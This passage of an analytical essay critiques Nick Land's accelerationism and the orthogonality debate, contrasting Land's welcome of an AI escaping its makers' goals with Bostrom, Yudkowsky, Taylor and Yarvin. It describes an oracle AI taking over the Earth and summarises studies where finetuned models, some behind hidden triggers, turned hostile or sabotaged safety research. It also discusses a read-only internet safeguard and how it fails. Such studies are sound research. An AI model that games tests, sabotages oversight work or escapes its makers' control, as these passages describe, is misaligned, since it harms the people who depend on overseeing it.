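If competitive pressure were as constant as Land claims, periods of relief from it should be short. Japan's rulers cut off most foreign trade from the 1630s until American warships arrived in 1853. Land could cite the warships as proof that no society escapes selection forever. A sceptic could answer that two centuries is a long time, and that an AI policy would be a great success if it lasted even 20 years.

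Land has conceded much of this himself. Lyddon's *notes towards an accelerationist theology* quotes Land's early book on Georges Bataille, where he says that capitalism has never existed as a finished system because political intervention has always held back the more destructive possibilities of competition. He goes further in the conversation with Lê, saying that ordinary property exists by permission of a political authority and that free-market economists have no good account of how capital defends itself against that authority. To those who expect governments that abuse property rights to suffer the consequences, he answers that people go through one economic disaster after another without learning from them.

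If governments can damage their economies for decades and stay in power, it is hard to maintain that nobody can restrain capital. Competition between states is then loose enough for them to impose six months of testing. Companies with a comfortable lead have similar room, and OpenAI paused some of its own training in 2026. Land can still reply that politics delays without deciding anything. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, a later essay summarising the doctrine, he also predicts that people will be too slow to deal with the process coherently, because it speeds up while they deliberate. This is a better argument than the one about selection, but it applies much less to tests that a laboratory has already designed than to rules that take ten years to draft.

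### Whether the work moves elsewhere

The third premise relies on Land's idea of exit. In posts such as "Capital Escapes", he argues that money can be moved and hidden, so politicians will never control it. On this view, a country that regulates AI strictly would lose its researchers to one that doesn't.

Medicine is a counterexample. Since 1962, American law has required companies to show that a new drug works before they sell it, and the trials take years. Drug companies did not all leave, and they would have gained little by leaving, because the law applies to anyone who sells drugs in the United States. Regulators can control a product where it is sold, even if the laboratory is outside their jurisdiction.

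Governments have also restrained technologies that were useful or profitable. In 1963 President Kennedy feared a world with fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are still only nine. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, even though chemical companies profited from them. The record on biological weapons is worse. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them and then secretly ran an enormous programme. This was perhaps predictable, because the convention had no inspectors.

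Land would probably reply, with some justification, that none of these technologies improves itself. A bomb can't design the next bomb, and refrigerators still work with a different gas, but a country that gives up AI gives up an advantage in everything, including enforcing agreements. The drug example also applies only while the builder needs customers. An army doesn't need them, and neither does a company that uses its best system privately to build the next one. These cases disprove the claim that restraint always fails, but they leave open whether AI is an exception.

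People who say "China will do it anyway" assume that Chinese leaders would build a powerful AI without safeguards whatever other countries did, and that China having it first would be worse than anyone losing control of one. The first assumption is doubtful. Since 2023 the Chinese government has required security assessments for many AI services open to the public, and few governments are warier of anything that might rival their authority. In 2019 a Chinese court sent the scientist He Jiankui to prison after he made the first gene-edited babies, though many Westerners would have expected China to go ahead with such work. Chinese officials can also say "America will do it anyway", and each side can then treat the other's belief as evidence for its own.

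The two countries' position also differs from that of Alder and Birch. The most advanced chips need machines that for years only the Dutch firm ASML has sold, and since 2022 the United States has restricted what China can buy. That gives the leader some time for tests. Inspectors could also count very large data centres, which are hard to hide. The advantage may not last, since better algorithms let smaller data centres do the same work, and no treaty yet provides for the counting. An agreement would therefore be difficult and need intrusive inspection, but trying to reach one would not be futile.

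### Other places the process could end

In *Teleoplexy*, Land himself describes how the process might fail. He expects companies, research institutions, cities and states, especially their intelligence agencies, to channel the development of AI, and their peculiarities to affect the result. On some paths, he writes, they might abort the singularity in the name of a "friendly AI" or a "singleton", a single order strong enough to stop any rival from displacing it. A state controlled by left-wing accelerationists, he adds, could deliberately disrupt the process. He also treats the singularity as an expectation that research might disconfirm. The essay is much more cautious than *Meltdown* and contradicts the claim that nobody can restrain the process.

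One sympathetic reader of Xenosystems with a background in alignment research has argued that Land's theory of government makes a singleton more plausible than Land would like. The theory, which Land calls meta-neocameralism, describes a world full of Yarvin's company-like states, in which bad states fail, people leave for better ones and everyone learns from the failures. But if the theory can explain why some regimes fail, a clever regime could use it to predict which policies would fail without trying them. The better it got at this, the less anyone would gain by leaving, and those who left would give up the advantages of size. Eventually the regime might have no competitors. So either Land's theory does not describe how governments succeed, or a government that applied it could end the competition.

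Land would most likely reply that a regime with no competitors would stop learning. He insists that a test is real only if it can destroy the loser, and a regime that simulates its own failure has an interest in surviving the simulation. This is a serious problem for human rulers, who rarely commission honest accounts of their faults, but it may be a smaller one for a machine that can run thousands of copies of a plan. The objection to Land shows only that competition could lead to something other than more competition, and it leaves open whether such a regime would be kind.

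Another reply is that a superintelligence that cared about human beings might last even if it were less stable than Pythia, Land's name for an unconstrained, self-improving machine intelligence. Some writers on AI safety accept that Pythia is the most likely outcome. They argue that systems that devote all their resources to gaining power will tend to outgrow systems that don't, and that even a singleton could decay because its parts might begin to compete with each other. But diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, and it still lasts for generations. A superintelligence that cared about human beings might treat drift in its own goals as a threat, check itself for it, and return to an earlier copy whenever it found any. Proofs that nobody can verify or control every possible program don't rule out verifying one that its builders chose because it was easy to check.

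Nobody has built such a system, and the people who make this argument think today's methods fall far short of it. They want stricter safeguards than almost anyone else, because they agree with Land about what happens without them.

### From a forecast to a preference

Even if someone is certain to build a superintelligence, safeguards could still matter, because they might affect which one is built. Land has written at length about the QWERTY keyboard, which outlasted the typewriter because everyone had already learned it. He presents it as a ratchet, where an early choice closes off later ones. The goals that engineers give an early AI might last in a similar way, particularly if the AI protects them. Land denies that such fixed goals would survive in a very intelligent machine, but he needs a theory of minds to support this, and his theory of markets doesn't provide one.

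Even if nobody can restrain capitalism, it doesn't follow that anyone should side with it. Lê says academics keep asking whether he is in favour of all this, a question he considers beside the point. Land agrees: "Totally." Yet a few minutes earlier Land had said of his old teachers, "insofar as Deleuze and Guattari are accelerationists, I love them", and that insofar as they are not, he doesn't, which suggests that he favours acceleration as well as predicting it.

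## The argument that intelligence should set its own goals

Most AI safety researchers want to give a powerful AI a goal chosen by people and ensure that it keeps that goal however intelligent it becomes. Land thinks this can't work and that it would be a disgrace if it did. He bases this view on a theory of minds that he sketched in a handful of Xenosystems posts, mostly from 2013 and 2014, while arguing with other neoreactionaries and with people who worry about AI.

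### The oracle and its button

"Pythia Unbound" is Land's response to a 2013 essay in the magazine Aeon, in which the journalist Ross Andersen interviewed Bostrom and his colleagues at Oxford. One of them, Daniel Dewey, described an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Land took the name Pythia from the title of the priestess who gave the oracles at Delphi.

Dewey's oracle has a button on its side that somebody presses whenever the oracle solves an engineering problem. The oracle's only goal is to collect as many presses as possible over the whole future. For years it answers well, so people rely on it and tell it more and more. Then somebody asks for a cure for a rare disease, and the oracle supplies the genetic sequence of a virus. People make the virus, which turns out to be a tiny factory under the oracle's control. The factory builds other machines, and soon much of the Earth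 is equipment for pressing the button and protecting it from every threat, including people and the eventual expansion of the Sun.

Dewey meant this as a warning, but Land cheers the oracle on. He tells it to forget the button, improve its own intelligence and turn the solar system into computing machinery, because, he says, imbeciles have run the Earth for long enough. Andersen's essay also explains how hard it would be to keep such a mind in a sealed box, and Land asks whether anyone has ever made the cosmic case for human extinction so clearly.

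Land is partly joking, but he has also changed the story. Dewey's oracle escapes its makers but keeps the goal they gave it, and it takes over the Earth to get its button pressed. Land would despise such a machine. To welcome the escape, he has to assume that a machine clever enough to escape is also clever enough to abandon that goal. He spends the rest of his argument trying to justify that assumption.

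### Land's case in five steps

A final value is something a mind wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants because it helps to get something else. Most people want money instrumentally and their children's happiness finally. With those terms, Land's argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nature makes final values only by enlarging instrumental ones.
2. A mind that is able to improve itself will revise its goals.
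3. A mind that optimises itself will beat a mind bound to an outside goal.
4. Nobody can reason against trusting reason.
5. So people should welcome a machine that escapes its makers' goals.

Land wrote "Against Orthogonality" after a long argument on Twitter with Michael Anissimov, who thought intelligence should serve values from outside itself. The blogger Malcolm Pollack quotes the central passage in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017). Land begins with Omohundro's basic drives, such as self-preservation and gaining resources, which his opponents also accept. He claims that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", because nature "has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy [overgrowth] of an instrumental value".

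Land considers the drive to become more intelligent the greatest of these drives. He compares it to self-cultivation, the Confucian ideal of working on one's own mind and character. In "More Thought" he writes that intelligence, "to become anything, has to be a value for itself", and he treats a mind that permanently serves someone else's goal as less than fully intelligent. "Stupid Monsters" applies this to the paperclip maximiser. Land says there that thinking is something a mind does to itself, so an advanced mind could not spend centuries improving its methods without ever examining what they are for.

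Land explains the will-to-think most fully in a post of that title, which answers Nyan Sandwich, the blogger who wanted to capture Gnon. Nyan had said that, given the choice, he would steer the future towards human flourishing rather than leave it to Pythia. Land replies that a better mind would solve any problem better, including whatever problem Nyan cares about most, so making better minds should come before everything else. "Whatever we want (consistently) leads through Pythia," he writes, and concludes that Pythia is what we really want.

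Some readers treat this as practical advice. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* reports that some of Land's followers in San Francisco ask whether they should work to bring about an AI takeover as fast as possible.

In "Against Orthogonality", Land considers the objection that people are doomed if a superintelligence has only the basic drives. He says he has trouble seeing this as an argument at all, because the Sun will one day swell and burn the Earth, and nobody takes that as a reason to doubt astronomy. He is right that a claim can be both horrible and true. But the comparison only defends his forecast, and gives no reason to welcome that outcome or hasten it.

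### Where final values come from

The claim about nature is the most plausible part of the argument. Sugar was useful to our ancestors because it contained energy, and we still enjoy it when we already have far too much energy. Curiosity helped animals find food, and it now leads some people to spend their lives on number theory. Pollack accepts that love, loyalty and justice may also have begun as habits that helped social mammals pass on their genes.

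But these examples count against the claim that the basic drives are the only real purposes. A mathematician who neglects her health for a proof is not pursuing self-preservation or resources. Her curiosity may have started as a means, but she now values it for itself, and it can override the drives it came from. If nature produces final values by enlarging instrumental ones, it has produced many different final values. Some people take vows of poverty and chastity, and it would be odd to call their purposes unreal because those purposes grew out of drives that helped their ancestors survive.

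The history of values in nature may also be a poor guide to machines. Evolution could only select for what helped animals reproduce, while engineers can reward a machine for anything they can measure, such as winning at chess or pleasing a customer, even if it would be no use to an animal. The machine may not end up with the goal they wanted, but the goal it does end up with depends on what they rewarded.

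Land also treats what is useful for any goal as if it were the only goal. People need money for a holiday whether they plan to climb a mountain or lie on a beach, but money isn't the purpose of the holiday. Similarly, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to cure malaria both have reasons to gain resources and become more intelligent, but their goals still differ.

The best defence of Land on this point comes from Vincent Lê, who regards the endless improvement of means as a condition of any goal-directed action. He treats the growth of intelligence as part of pursuing any goal, rather than as another goal like making paperclips or fighting malaria. He argues that a mind has to think and act to pursue anything, so anyone who wants anything is already committed to the means. Lê's version doesn't depend on a story about animals, and it explains why Land thinks his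 opponents contradict themselves when they try to value something else above intelligence.

Needing intelligence for every goal still doesn't make intelligence the purpose. People need to breathe to do anything, but they don't live in order to breathe, and they stop caring about extra oxygen once they have enough. Lê could answer that nobody has enough intelligence while a rival is getting more. That may be true in a race, but then the race creates the endless demand for intelligence, and that demand would end with the race.

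It is also unclear what a mind that wanted only intelligence would be improving. Bostrom uses the word to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a machine would need some ends before anyone could say it had become better at reaching them. In "What is Intelligence?", Land defines it instead as the production of local order, by which a system guides things into improbable states and corrects itself as it goes. This definition doesn't mention goals, but a solar system full of perfectly stacked paperclips is also extremely improbable. The paperclip maximiser therefore seems very intelligent by Land's definition, and he needs something more to explain why it is stupid.

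### What Bostrom and Yudkowsky claim

Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, and allowed for exceptions. For example, a very simple mind can't have a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a mind whose goal is to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also compatible with the existence of moral truths, because a machine might know them all and not care about them.

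Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the AI safety organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends a stronger version. He claims that a mind with a strange goal need not be harder to build than a mind with an ordinary one, apart from any difficulty in the goal itself. If aliens offered us an enormous sum for every paperclip we made, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. How many paperclips a plan will produce is a question of fact. A machine that can answer such questions well, and that carries out whichever plan would produce the most paperclips, would be a paperclip maximiser.

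Land is right that a mind needs some motive to think, since thinking takes time and energy. But a machine that wants to make paperclips already has a motive, because thinking hard helps it make more of them.

Yudkowsky once held something close to the opposite view. As a teenager in the 1990s, he wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. He reasoned that if life had a meaning, a superintelligence would discover it and act on it, and if life had no meaning, nothing would be lost. He later decided that he had assumed a ghost in the machine, separate from the program, that would look over the program and choose the right thing. The program itself would make every choice, and nothing would cause it to seek what is right if it had been written without that concern.

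### Whether a clever mind would keep its goal

Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect a clever machine to protect its goal, because it would judge any change by the goal it already has. Bostrom mentions some exceptions. For instance, a paperclip maximiser might change its goal to get help from other agents if they could read its mind and refused to trade with anyone who wanted paperclips. Even then, it would make the change for the sake of paperclips.

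Land replies that even evolution could not give humans a lasting goal. For billions of years it selected living things solely for getting their genes into later generations, and no engineer will ever train a machine so long or so consistently. Yet it produced people who use contraception and write philosophy. He adds that Moses had no more success in fixing human behaviour with commandments, and concludes that a few programmers will certainly not make a machine's goals last.

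Yudkowsky uses the same history to argue that alignment is difficult. Both men conclude that training a mind to produce a result doesn't make it want that result. But nobody ever wanted, as a final goal, to maximise copies of their genes. Evolution gave people desires for sex, food, company and status, which used to have that effect. A couple who decide not to have children are following desires they already had, not giving up an earlier goal of spreading their genes. So the example shows that makers can fail to give a mind the goal they intended, but not that a mind will give up a goal it really has.

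People do sometimes change their deepest values after thinking about them, and this is better evidence for Land. Someone may leave a religion or stop eating meat because of an argument. But such people usually have many values already, and the argument helps them notice that one conflicts with another. A machine with a single clear goal would have no other value to conflict with it. Nobody knows whether a very advanced machine would be that simple, and today's systems clearly are not.

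### Two pills for Gandhi

Yudkowsky uses a story about Gandhi to illustrate why an agent would protect its goals. Somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want people to die, and he knows that if he wanted to kill people, he would probably do it.

In "Will-to-Think", Land complains that this example is too easy because Gandhi can see exactly what the pill will do. He proposes another pill, which would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values, perhaps radically. Gandhi can't know beforehand how, because only the mind he would have afterwards could follow the reasoning. Land thinks that someone who takes this pill has the will-to-think. To refuse it, Gandhi must trust something more than intelligence to guide him to do the right thing, which Land considers a contradiction.

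This is a much better example, and it comes close to the real decision about building a superintelligence. But whether to take the pill depends on how much ability it gives, how likely it is to change the goal, and what the goal is. This is easiest to see with a machine.

Suppose an AI's only goal is to plant trees, and it can expect to plant one million. An engineer offers it an upgrade that would make it a hundred times as capable, but with a probability *q* that it would lose this goal. The upgraded AI would plant 100 million trees if it kept the goal and none if it lost it, so the expected number is 100(1 − *q*) million. This is more than one million whenever *q* is below 0.99, and in that case the AI should accept the upgrade. Even with a 98 per cent chance of losing the goal, the expected number is two million trees.

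So Land is right that a mind devoted to a fixed goal might gamble with that goal, but the tree planter gambles for the sake of trees. If the engineer also offers a hundredfold upgrade that is certain to preserve the goal, the tree planter will prefer it over the risky one at any *q* above zero, because 100 is more than 100(1 − *q*). A mind with the will-to-think has no reason to prefer either upgrade over the other. If a third upgrade offered 101 times the capability but was certain to erase any interest in trees, a mind with the will-to-think would choose it, while the tree planter would turn it down.

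The tree planter would also give up planting time for safeguards. Suppose *q* is one half, so the AI can expect 50 million trees from the upgrade. The engineer can run tests that would reduce *q* to one tenth but take up a tenth of the planting time. With the tests, the AI could expect 0.9 × 90 million, or 81 million trees, so it should ask for the tests.

The gamble also looks worse when the goal is modest. Imagine an AI whose only goal is to keep one old oak alive, and which has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding. An upgrade would raise that to 99 per cent if the goal survived. The AI should accept only if 0.99(1 − *q*) > 0.90, which means that *q*, the chance of losing the goal, must be below about 9 per cent. Most people are more like the guardian of the oak than the tree planter. They want their families to be safe and their lives to go well, and a mind a hundred times as powerful can't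 make those things a hundred times better. The gamble is worse still if the upgraded machine might do harm, for example by felling the oak to make room for something else.

Gandhi has options besides taking or refusing the pill, although Land calls the choice a straight yes or no. He could look for a slower way to become more intelligent, or give the pill to somebody who can be stopped if it goes wrong. He could also think for a few years about which changes to his values he would regard as improvements, then decide. All of these options use intelligence, and they are roughly what people mean when they ask a laboratory to test a system before switching it on.

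A defender of Land could say that the pill only illustrates what thinking does anyway. Anybody who reflects for long enough will change some of their values in ways they didn't foresee, and refusing to reflect in order to avoid this means choosing to stay stupid. That's a reasonable point about people. But when Gandhi changes his mind by thinking, he can check each step, notice if he is starting to approve of murder, and go back, and the pill would take away his ability to do any of this.

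### Trusting reason

Land claims that nobody can reason against trusting reason. He is partly right, because anyone who argues that we should stop thinking has relied on thinking to reach that conclusion. He writes that if some people decide by thinking and others decide without it, "only one side is able to think the problem through without subverting itself".

But his opponents can reject his argument without distrusting reason, because they need only deny that more reasoning power is the highest goal. A man can rely on a map at every turn on his way home without caring more about maps than about his home. Nyan could likewise think as carefully as possible about how to make human life flourish, conclude that unleashing Pythia would end human life, and decide against it without contradicting himself.

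Land also moves from trusting one's own reasoning to trusting whoever is more intelligent, which is much riskier. A beginner at chess should take a grandmaster's advice if the two are on the same team, but not if they are opponents, because the grandmaster's skill then makes his advice dangerous. Before people let a superior mind solve their problems, they need some reason to think it is trying to solve them.

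### What wins and what is good

Land thinks arguing settles little in the end and that the practical question is who will win. He says any mind that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will beat one that pursues any other goal. He therefore expects competition, which he sees as a process of selection in both economies and nature, to favour such a mind.

This argument underestimates machines with other goals. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI and writes as jessicata, reviewed Land's collected posts in *Book review* (2024). She observes that a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser would agree for a very long time about what to do next. Each would gather energy, build computers and send probes to other stars, and they would disagree about what to do with the results, perhaps millions of years later. Each would also improve itself as readily as Pythia, because doing so would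 serve its goal.

A machine with an outside goal falls behind only if it spends resources on that goal while it is still competing. Suppose Pythia reinvests everything and doubles its resources each year, while a rival spends a little on its goal and grows by 99 per cent a year. Pythia would be about 5 per cent larger after ten years, about 65 per cent larger after a hundred, and 150 times as large after a thousand. If the rival spent nothing on its goal until it had won, it would never fall behind.

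Land is still partly right. A paperclip maximiser can put off making paperclips while it competes, but a machine that cares about living people has to keep them fed and breathing throughout the race, which would put it at a disadvantage to Pythia. On Earth, where people take up a lot of space, the disadvantage might be considerable. It would be trivial for a machine that could use the whole output of the Sun, since less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. The dangerous period is therefore the early one, when the machines are still small and close together.

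Even if Pythia would win anyway, it doesn't follow that Pythia would be good. Rats have thrived on islands where sailors introduced them, but that doesn't prove they are better than the birds whose eggs they ate. The philosopher Reza Negarestani, whose early work owed a lot to Land, accuses him of the same mistake in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025). He thinks Land treats the inevitability of an outcome as a reason to approve of it. Negarestani also wants reason to remake humanity, so he isn't objecting out of loyalty to human beings as they are. But he thinks that reason has to be answerable to reasons, and that Land has made himself immune to them.

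Land says that looking outside nature for a supreme purpose has no prospect of success. Pollack replies that Land can believe this but can't know it. If Land is wrong, Pollack argues, there may be purposes that stand above intelligence. If he is right, nature doesn't tell anyone what to value, and people are free to choose. They might choose to understand what makes human societies healthy and happy, or to love their neighbours. The growth of intelligence would be another option, with no special authority. Pollack sides with the ordinary human concerns that Land calls "monkey business".

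Uriel Fiori, one of Pollack's readers, defended Land by arguing that if intelligence is what survives, even people who don't value it for itself would do well to side with it. This would be good advice if the winner rewarded its supporters. But Land gives no reason to expect that Pythia would, and a machine that pursues only its own intelligence would have no use for past supporters unless they could still help it think.

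### The obliqueness thesis

Taylor disagrees with both Bostrom and Land. Bostrom's word "orthogonal" describes intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, so that a mind can move along either one without moving along the other. Land proposes a diagonal, on which a mind's goals move towards intelligence itself as the mind becomes more intelligent. Taylor calls her own view the obliqueness thesis because an oblique line lies somewhere between the two. She argues that a mind can't be divided neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which don't change with it.

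One of her reasons concerns consistency. Suppose somebody prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one they prefer. A trader can sell them an apple for their banana, then a cherry for the apple, then a banana for the cherry. They now have a banana again but are three pennies poorer, and the trader can start over. Economists call this a money pump. A more intelligent mind is better at noticing such traps, so it will tend to have more consistent preferences. Intelligence therefore does affect what a mind wants. But countless sets of preferences are consistent, including a preference for as many paperclips as possible, and avoiding money pumps is no reason to choose one of them over another.

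Another reason is that minds describe the world in terms that may turn out to be wrong. A child who wants to please Father Christmas has to want something else after learning that he doesn't exist. The child might decide to please their parents, or might simply want the presents, and the original wish doesn't determine which. A machine could face the same problem if it learned a new physics and its goal used terms from the old one. Taylor asks which arrangement of the stars a rabbit would prefer. A rabbit couldn't have a view on that without first thinking a great deal. People face a similar problem when they try to apply their values to a future they barely understand.

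For this reason Taylor accepts much of the will-to-think. She says she would take Land's intelligence pill herself, and that it would be foolish to freeze people's current values as a machine's permanent goal. Thoughtful people on the safety side mostly agree with her about not freezing values. They want a machine that lets people go on reflecting, or one that works out what people would want if they thought for longer.

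But she doesn't think Land has refuted Yudkowsky. She sees no good reason to doubt that something very close to a paperclip maximiser is possible in theory, though she is much less sure that anyone could build one or that one is likely to appear. She thinks Land mostly argued against a weaker opponent, the sort of neoreactionary who takes existing human values as obvious and complete. Her position offers little reassurance to either side. Engineers can't install a goal and rely on it if goals change as intelligence grows, and if those goals don't all converge, nobody can rely on a superintelligence to arrive at anything that people, or even Land, would admire.

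### A test with present models

Researchers can't yet observe a superintelligence reconsidering its goals, but they can test whether a model's values are as independent of its skills as a simple reading of orthogonality suggests. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which they were not.

The researchers began with GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless. They trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. The examples contained nothing about AI, politics or how to treat people. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

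On eight questions that the researchers had selected, the new model gave a harmful or hostile answer about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave users dangerous advice. On a broader set of questions that they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. The researchers published the work in *Nature* in January 2026 and reported rates of up to about 50 per cent in a more capable model.

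In the control experiments, a model that the researchers trained on secure code stayed normal. So did a model that they trained on the same insecure code, but with requests in which the user wanted it for a computer security class. The code alone therefore didn't cause the harm, which seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. In the original version, the assistant was hiding dangerous flaws from a user who trusted it. In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request, and it gave hostile answers to other questions only when the trigger was there. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have thought that model was safe.

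Other groups soon extended the result. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice and dangerous sports tips instead of code. They got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and saw the effect even in a model with half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of affected models and found a pattern they linked to a "toxic persona", the kind of voice a model learns from villains in its training text. Strengthening the pattern made the answers worse, and weakening it made them better. Training on a few hundred good examples brought an affected model back to normal.

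*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, published by Anthropic researchers later in 2025, showed that something similar can happen without a dataset of bad answers. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in other ways. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated but mostly didn't behave badly in other ways.

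These results support Land on one point. A model's values are connected to everything else it has learned, and its makers can change them without meaning to. A company therefore can't set a model's goal separately, like the temperature on an oven. The findings also fit well with Taylor's account of minds that don't divide neatly.

They don't support his claim about how values develop. The altered models didn't turn towards self-cultivation or start putting intelligence above everything else. Many of their answers sounded like a stereotypical film villain, which is what one would expect if they had picked up a character from human writing. The direction of the change also depended on the training, and researchers could easily reverse it. GPT-4o had much the same abilities before and after but behaved very differently, which is roughly what Bostrom's thesis allows.

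None of these models revised a goal by reflecting on it. People altered the models from outside, and it isn't clear that the models had stable goals, since the same model would answer one question maliciously and the next politely. A superintelligence might be far more consistent, and it might understand its own workings well enough to resist this kind of training or undo it. Experiments on GPT-4o can't show whether a superintelligence would use that understanding to guard its goals, as Bostrom expects, or to replace them, as Land hopes. To find out, somebody would have to let a system redesign itself many times and check whether its original goal survived, and they would need good containment in case Land was right.

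## Neoreactionaries who think AI harmless or want it controlled

Land, Yarvin and Michael Anissimov all reject democracy, but they disagree about AI. Land's enthusiasm for Pythia is unusual even among neoreactionaries. Yarvin thinks no machine could become as powerful as Pythia, and he has told people who study AI risk to take their grant money to the beach. Anissimov, who argued against Land over orthogonality, wanted machines and markets to serve purposes that people chose.

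### Yarvin's two reasons

*Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?* records that Nintil's blogger endorsed an article by Yarvin on AI risk in June 2021. In 2022 Yarvin wrote about the subject at least twice more in his newsletter, Gray Mirror, in reply to Yudkowsky. He gives two reasons for his view in Gray Mirror's *Do not punch rationalists*: the power of intelligence is "sigmoidal", and AIs are "natural slaves", a phrase he takes from Aristotle.

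A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Yarvin thinks the cleverest living people are already near the level part. In *What's the LW take on Curtis Yarvin's article about AI safety?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader quotes his simplest example. Yarvin says a person understands addition much better than a cat does, but a machine with an IQ of 14,000 would not understand it much better than a person does.

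In Gray Mirror's *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, Yarvin argues that the returns should diminish because a clever mind that works through other people can only use ideas those people will accept. People who fear AI imagine it planting a line in a computer's log that turns the system administrator into its servant. Yarvin replies that an administrator ignores anything that looks like nonsense, and trusts a line in a log far less than an email from his boss. The administrator's own mind therefore limits what even a brilliant machine can get him to do.

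Yarvin also argues that intelligence can't replace information. He borrows the physicist Richard Feynman's problem of estimating the length of the Emperor of China's nose, which nobody has ever seen. A brilliant AI could study portraits of the Emperor's relatives and their DNA, and might guess better than any person, but the Emperor's doctor would always do better by measuring the nose with callipers.

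Yarvin makes the same objection to Yudkowsky's best-known scenario, in which an AI orders proteins over the internet, persuades somebody to mix them, and ends up with microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. He says nobody could design such machines by thought alone, because matter is too hard to simulate. He claims that scientists can't even calculate the boiling point of water to within 10 per cent. Yudkowsky had cited AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Yarvin answers that it learned the tricks evolution had already found, so it would be no help with devices unlike anything alive. He argues that the designer would have to build, test and rebuild, so a single emailed order would not be nearly enough.

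He also proposes an easier test. If enough intelligence could take over the world, it should easily be able to take over a high school. He asks readers to imagine a nerdy boy who has a perfectly obedient AI and wants to become homecoming king and run the staff and curriculum.

Yarvin's other reason does not depend on the curve flattening. According to the LessWrong discussion, he argued that an AI can act only in the virtual world, while people can also act in the physical one. In his view, people remain the AI's masters because it needs them to supply its electricity and they need it much less. He compares every program to a human being born with an exploding collar round his neck, and says that whoever has the code is the master, even if the slave is 10,000 times smarter.

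He concludes that AI researchers should find another mission, and he tells altruists to work for an accountable monarchy. He argues that governments have the most resources and a monopoly of force, and that large organisations work well only under one commander. One reader replied that resources and force also make government the most destructive organisation there is.

### The read-only machine

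Yarvin suggested that an owner who wanted an AI to learn from the live internet should let it make only GET requests, the kind a browser sends to ask a server for a web page. The AI could then read everything without changing anything, because changing something on a server, such as by ordering a book, normally takes a POST request. He firmly believed that nobody could send an email with a GET request, and said he would love to be proved wrong.

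Some readers obliged by pointing out that the rule is only a convention, and that some badly designed sites do perform actions in response to a GET request. Others reminded him of real attacks that had used only GET requests. Yarvin conceded the point ("you are right and I was wrong") but insisted he was still right in spirit. He wrote that some servers must be vulnerable to such requests, but that an infinite intelligence would not be infinitely better at finding them. He added that if anyone could take over servers all over the internet this way, surely somebody would already be trying.

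A reader replied with the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that was discovered in 2021 after years in public code, on millions of systems. So the fact that nobody is using a weakness is poor evidence that it doesn't exist. A machine that could read all the world's public code would probably find more such flaws than people have.

The concession weakens Yarvin's argument more than he admits, because a read-only rule is itself a safeguard. Somebody has to design it, check that it works and keep enforcing it when a rival's less restricted product sells better. Yarvin is arguing that an easy, obvious precaution is enough, not that AI is safe without any. His readers almost immediately found a flaw in the one he chose.

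He also asked why anyone would let a black box act on the world. Companies now do so to make money. They sell agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer for their users, because a system that can only read can't book a flight or repair a program.

### Whether intelligence levels off

On LessWrong, several readers objected that Yarvin had considered only how clever a mind is, not how fast it thinks. The blogger who writes Nintil came to agree, and on 14 June 2022 he withdrew his endorsement of Yarvin's argument, though he still accepted that intelligence has diminishing returns and that the world is unpredictable. He asked readers to imagine the whole of Google working at 100 times normal speed with no need for meetings. It would do a year's work in less than four days, and no human group could keep up with it, even if none of its minds were cleverer than a good engineer.

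Small improvements can also decide a contest. Jim Hines ran 100 metres in 9.95 seconds in 1968, and Usain Bolt ran it in 9.58 in 2009. Returns had diminished, with four decades of better training and equipment taking only about a third of a second off the time, but Bolt would still have finished about four metres ahead. If people and machines ever compete for something important, the machines could win by being only slightly better at it.

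Yarvin expects a mind smarter than a very smart human to find relatively few new patterns in the world. One of his readers pointed out that humanity went thousands of years without logarithms or calculus, and people in any of those centuries could have thought that little was left to find. Mathematics is a good test of this, because mathematicians need no laboratory. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

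Those problems had known answers, so the scores show a machine catching up with specialists rather than passing them. New theorems are better evidence. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model it had not made public. Many include proofs that a computer can check line by line, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. Mathematicians will need time to judge how many of the results are important. If many are, there were still plenty of patterns left to find.

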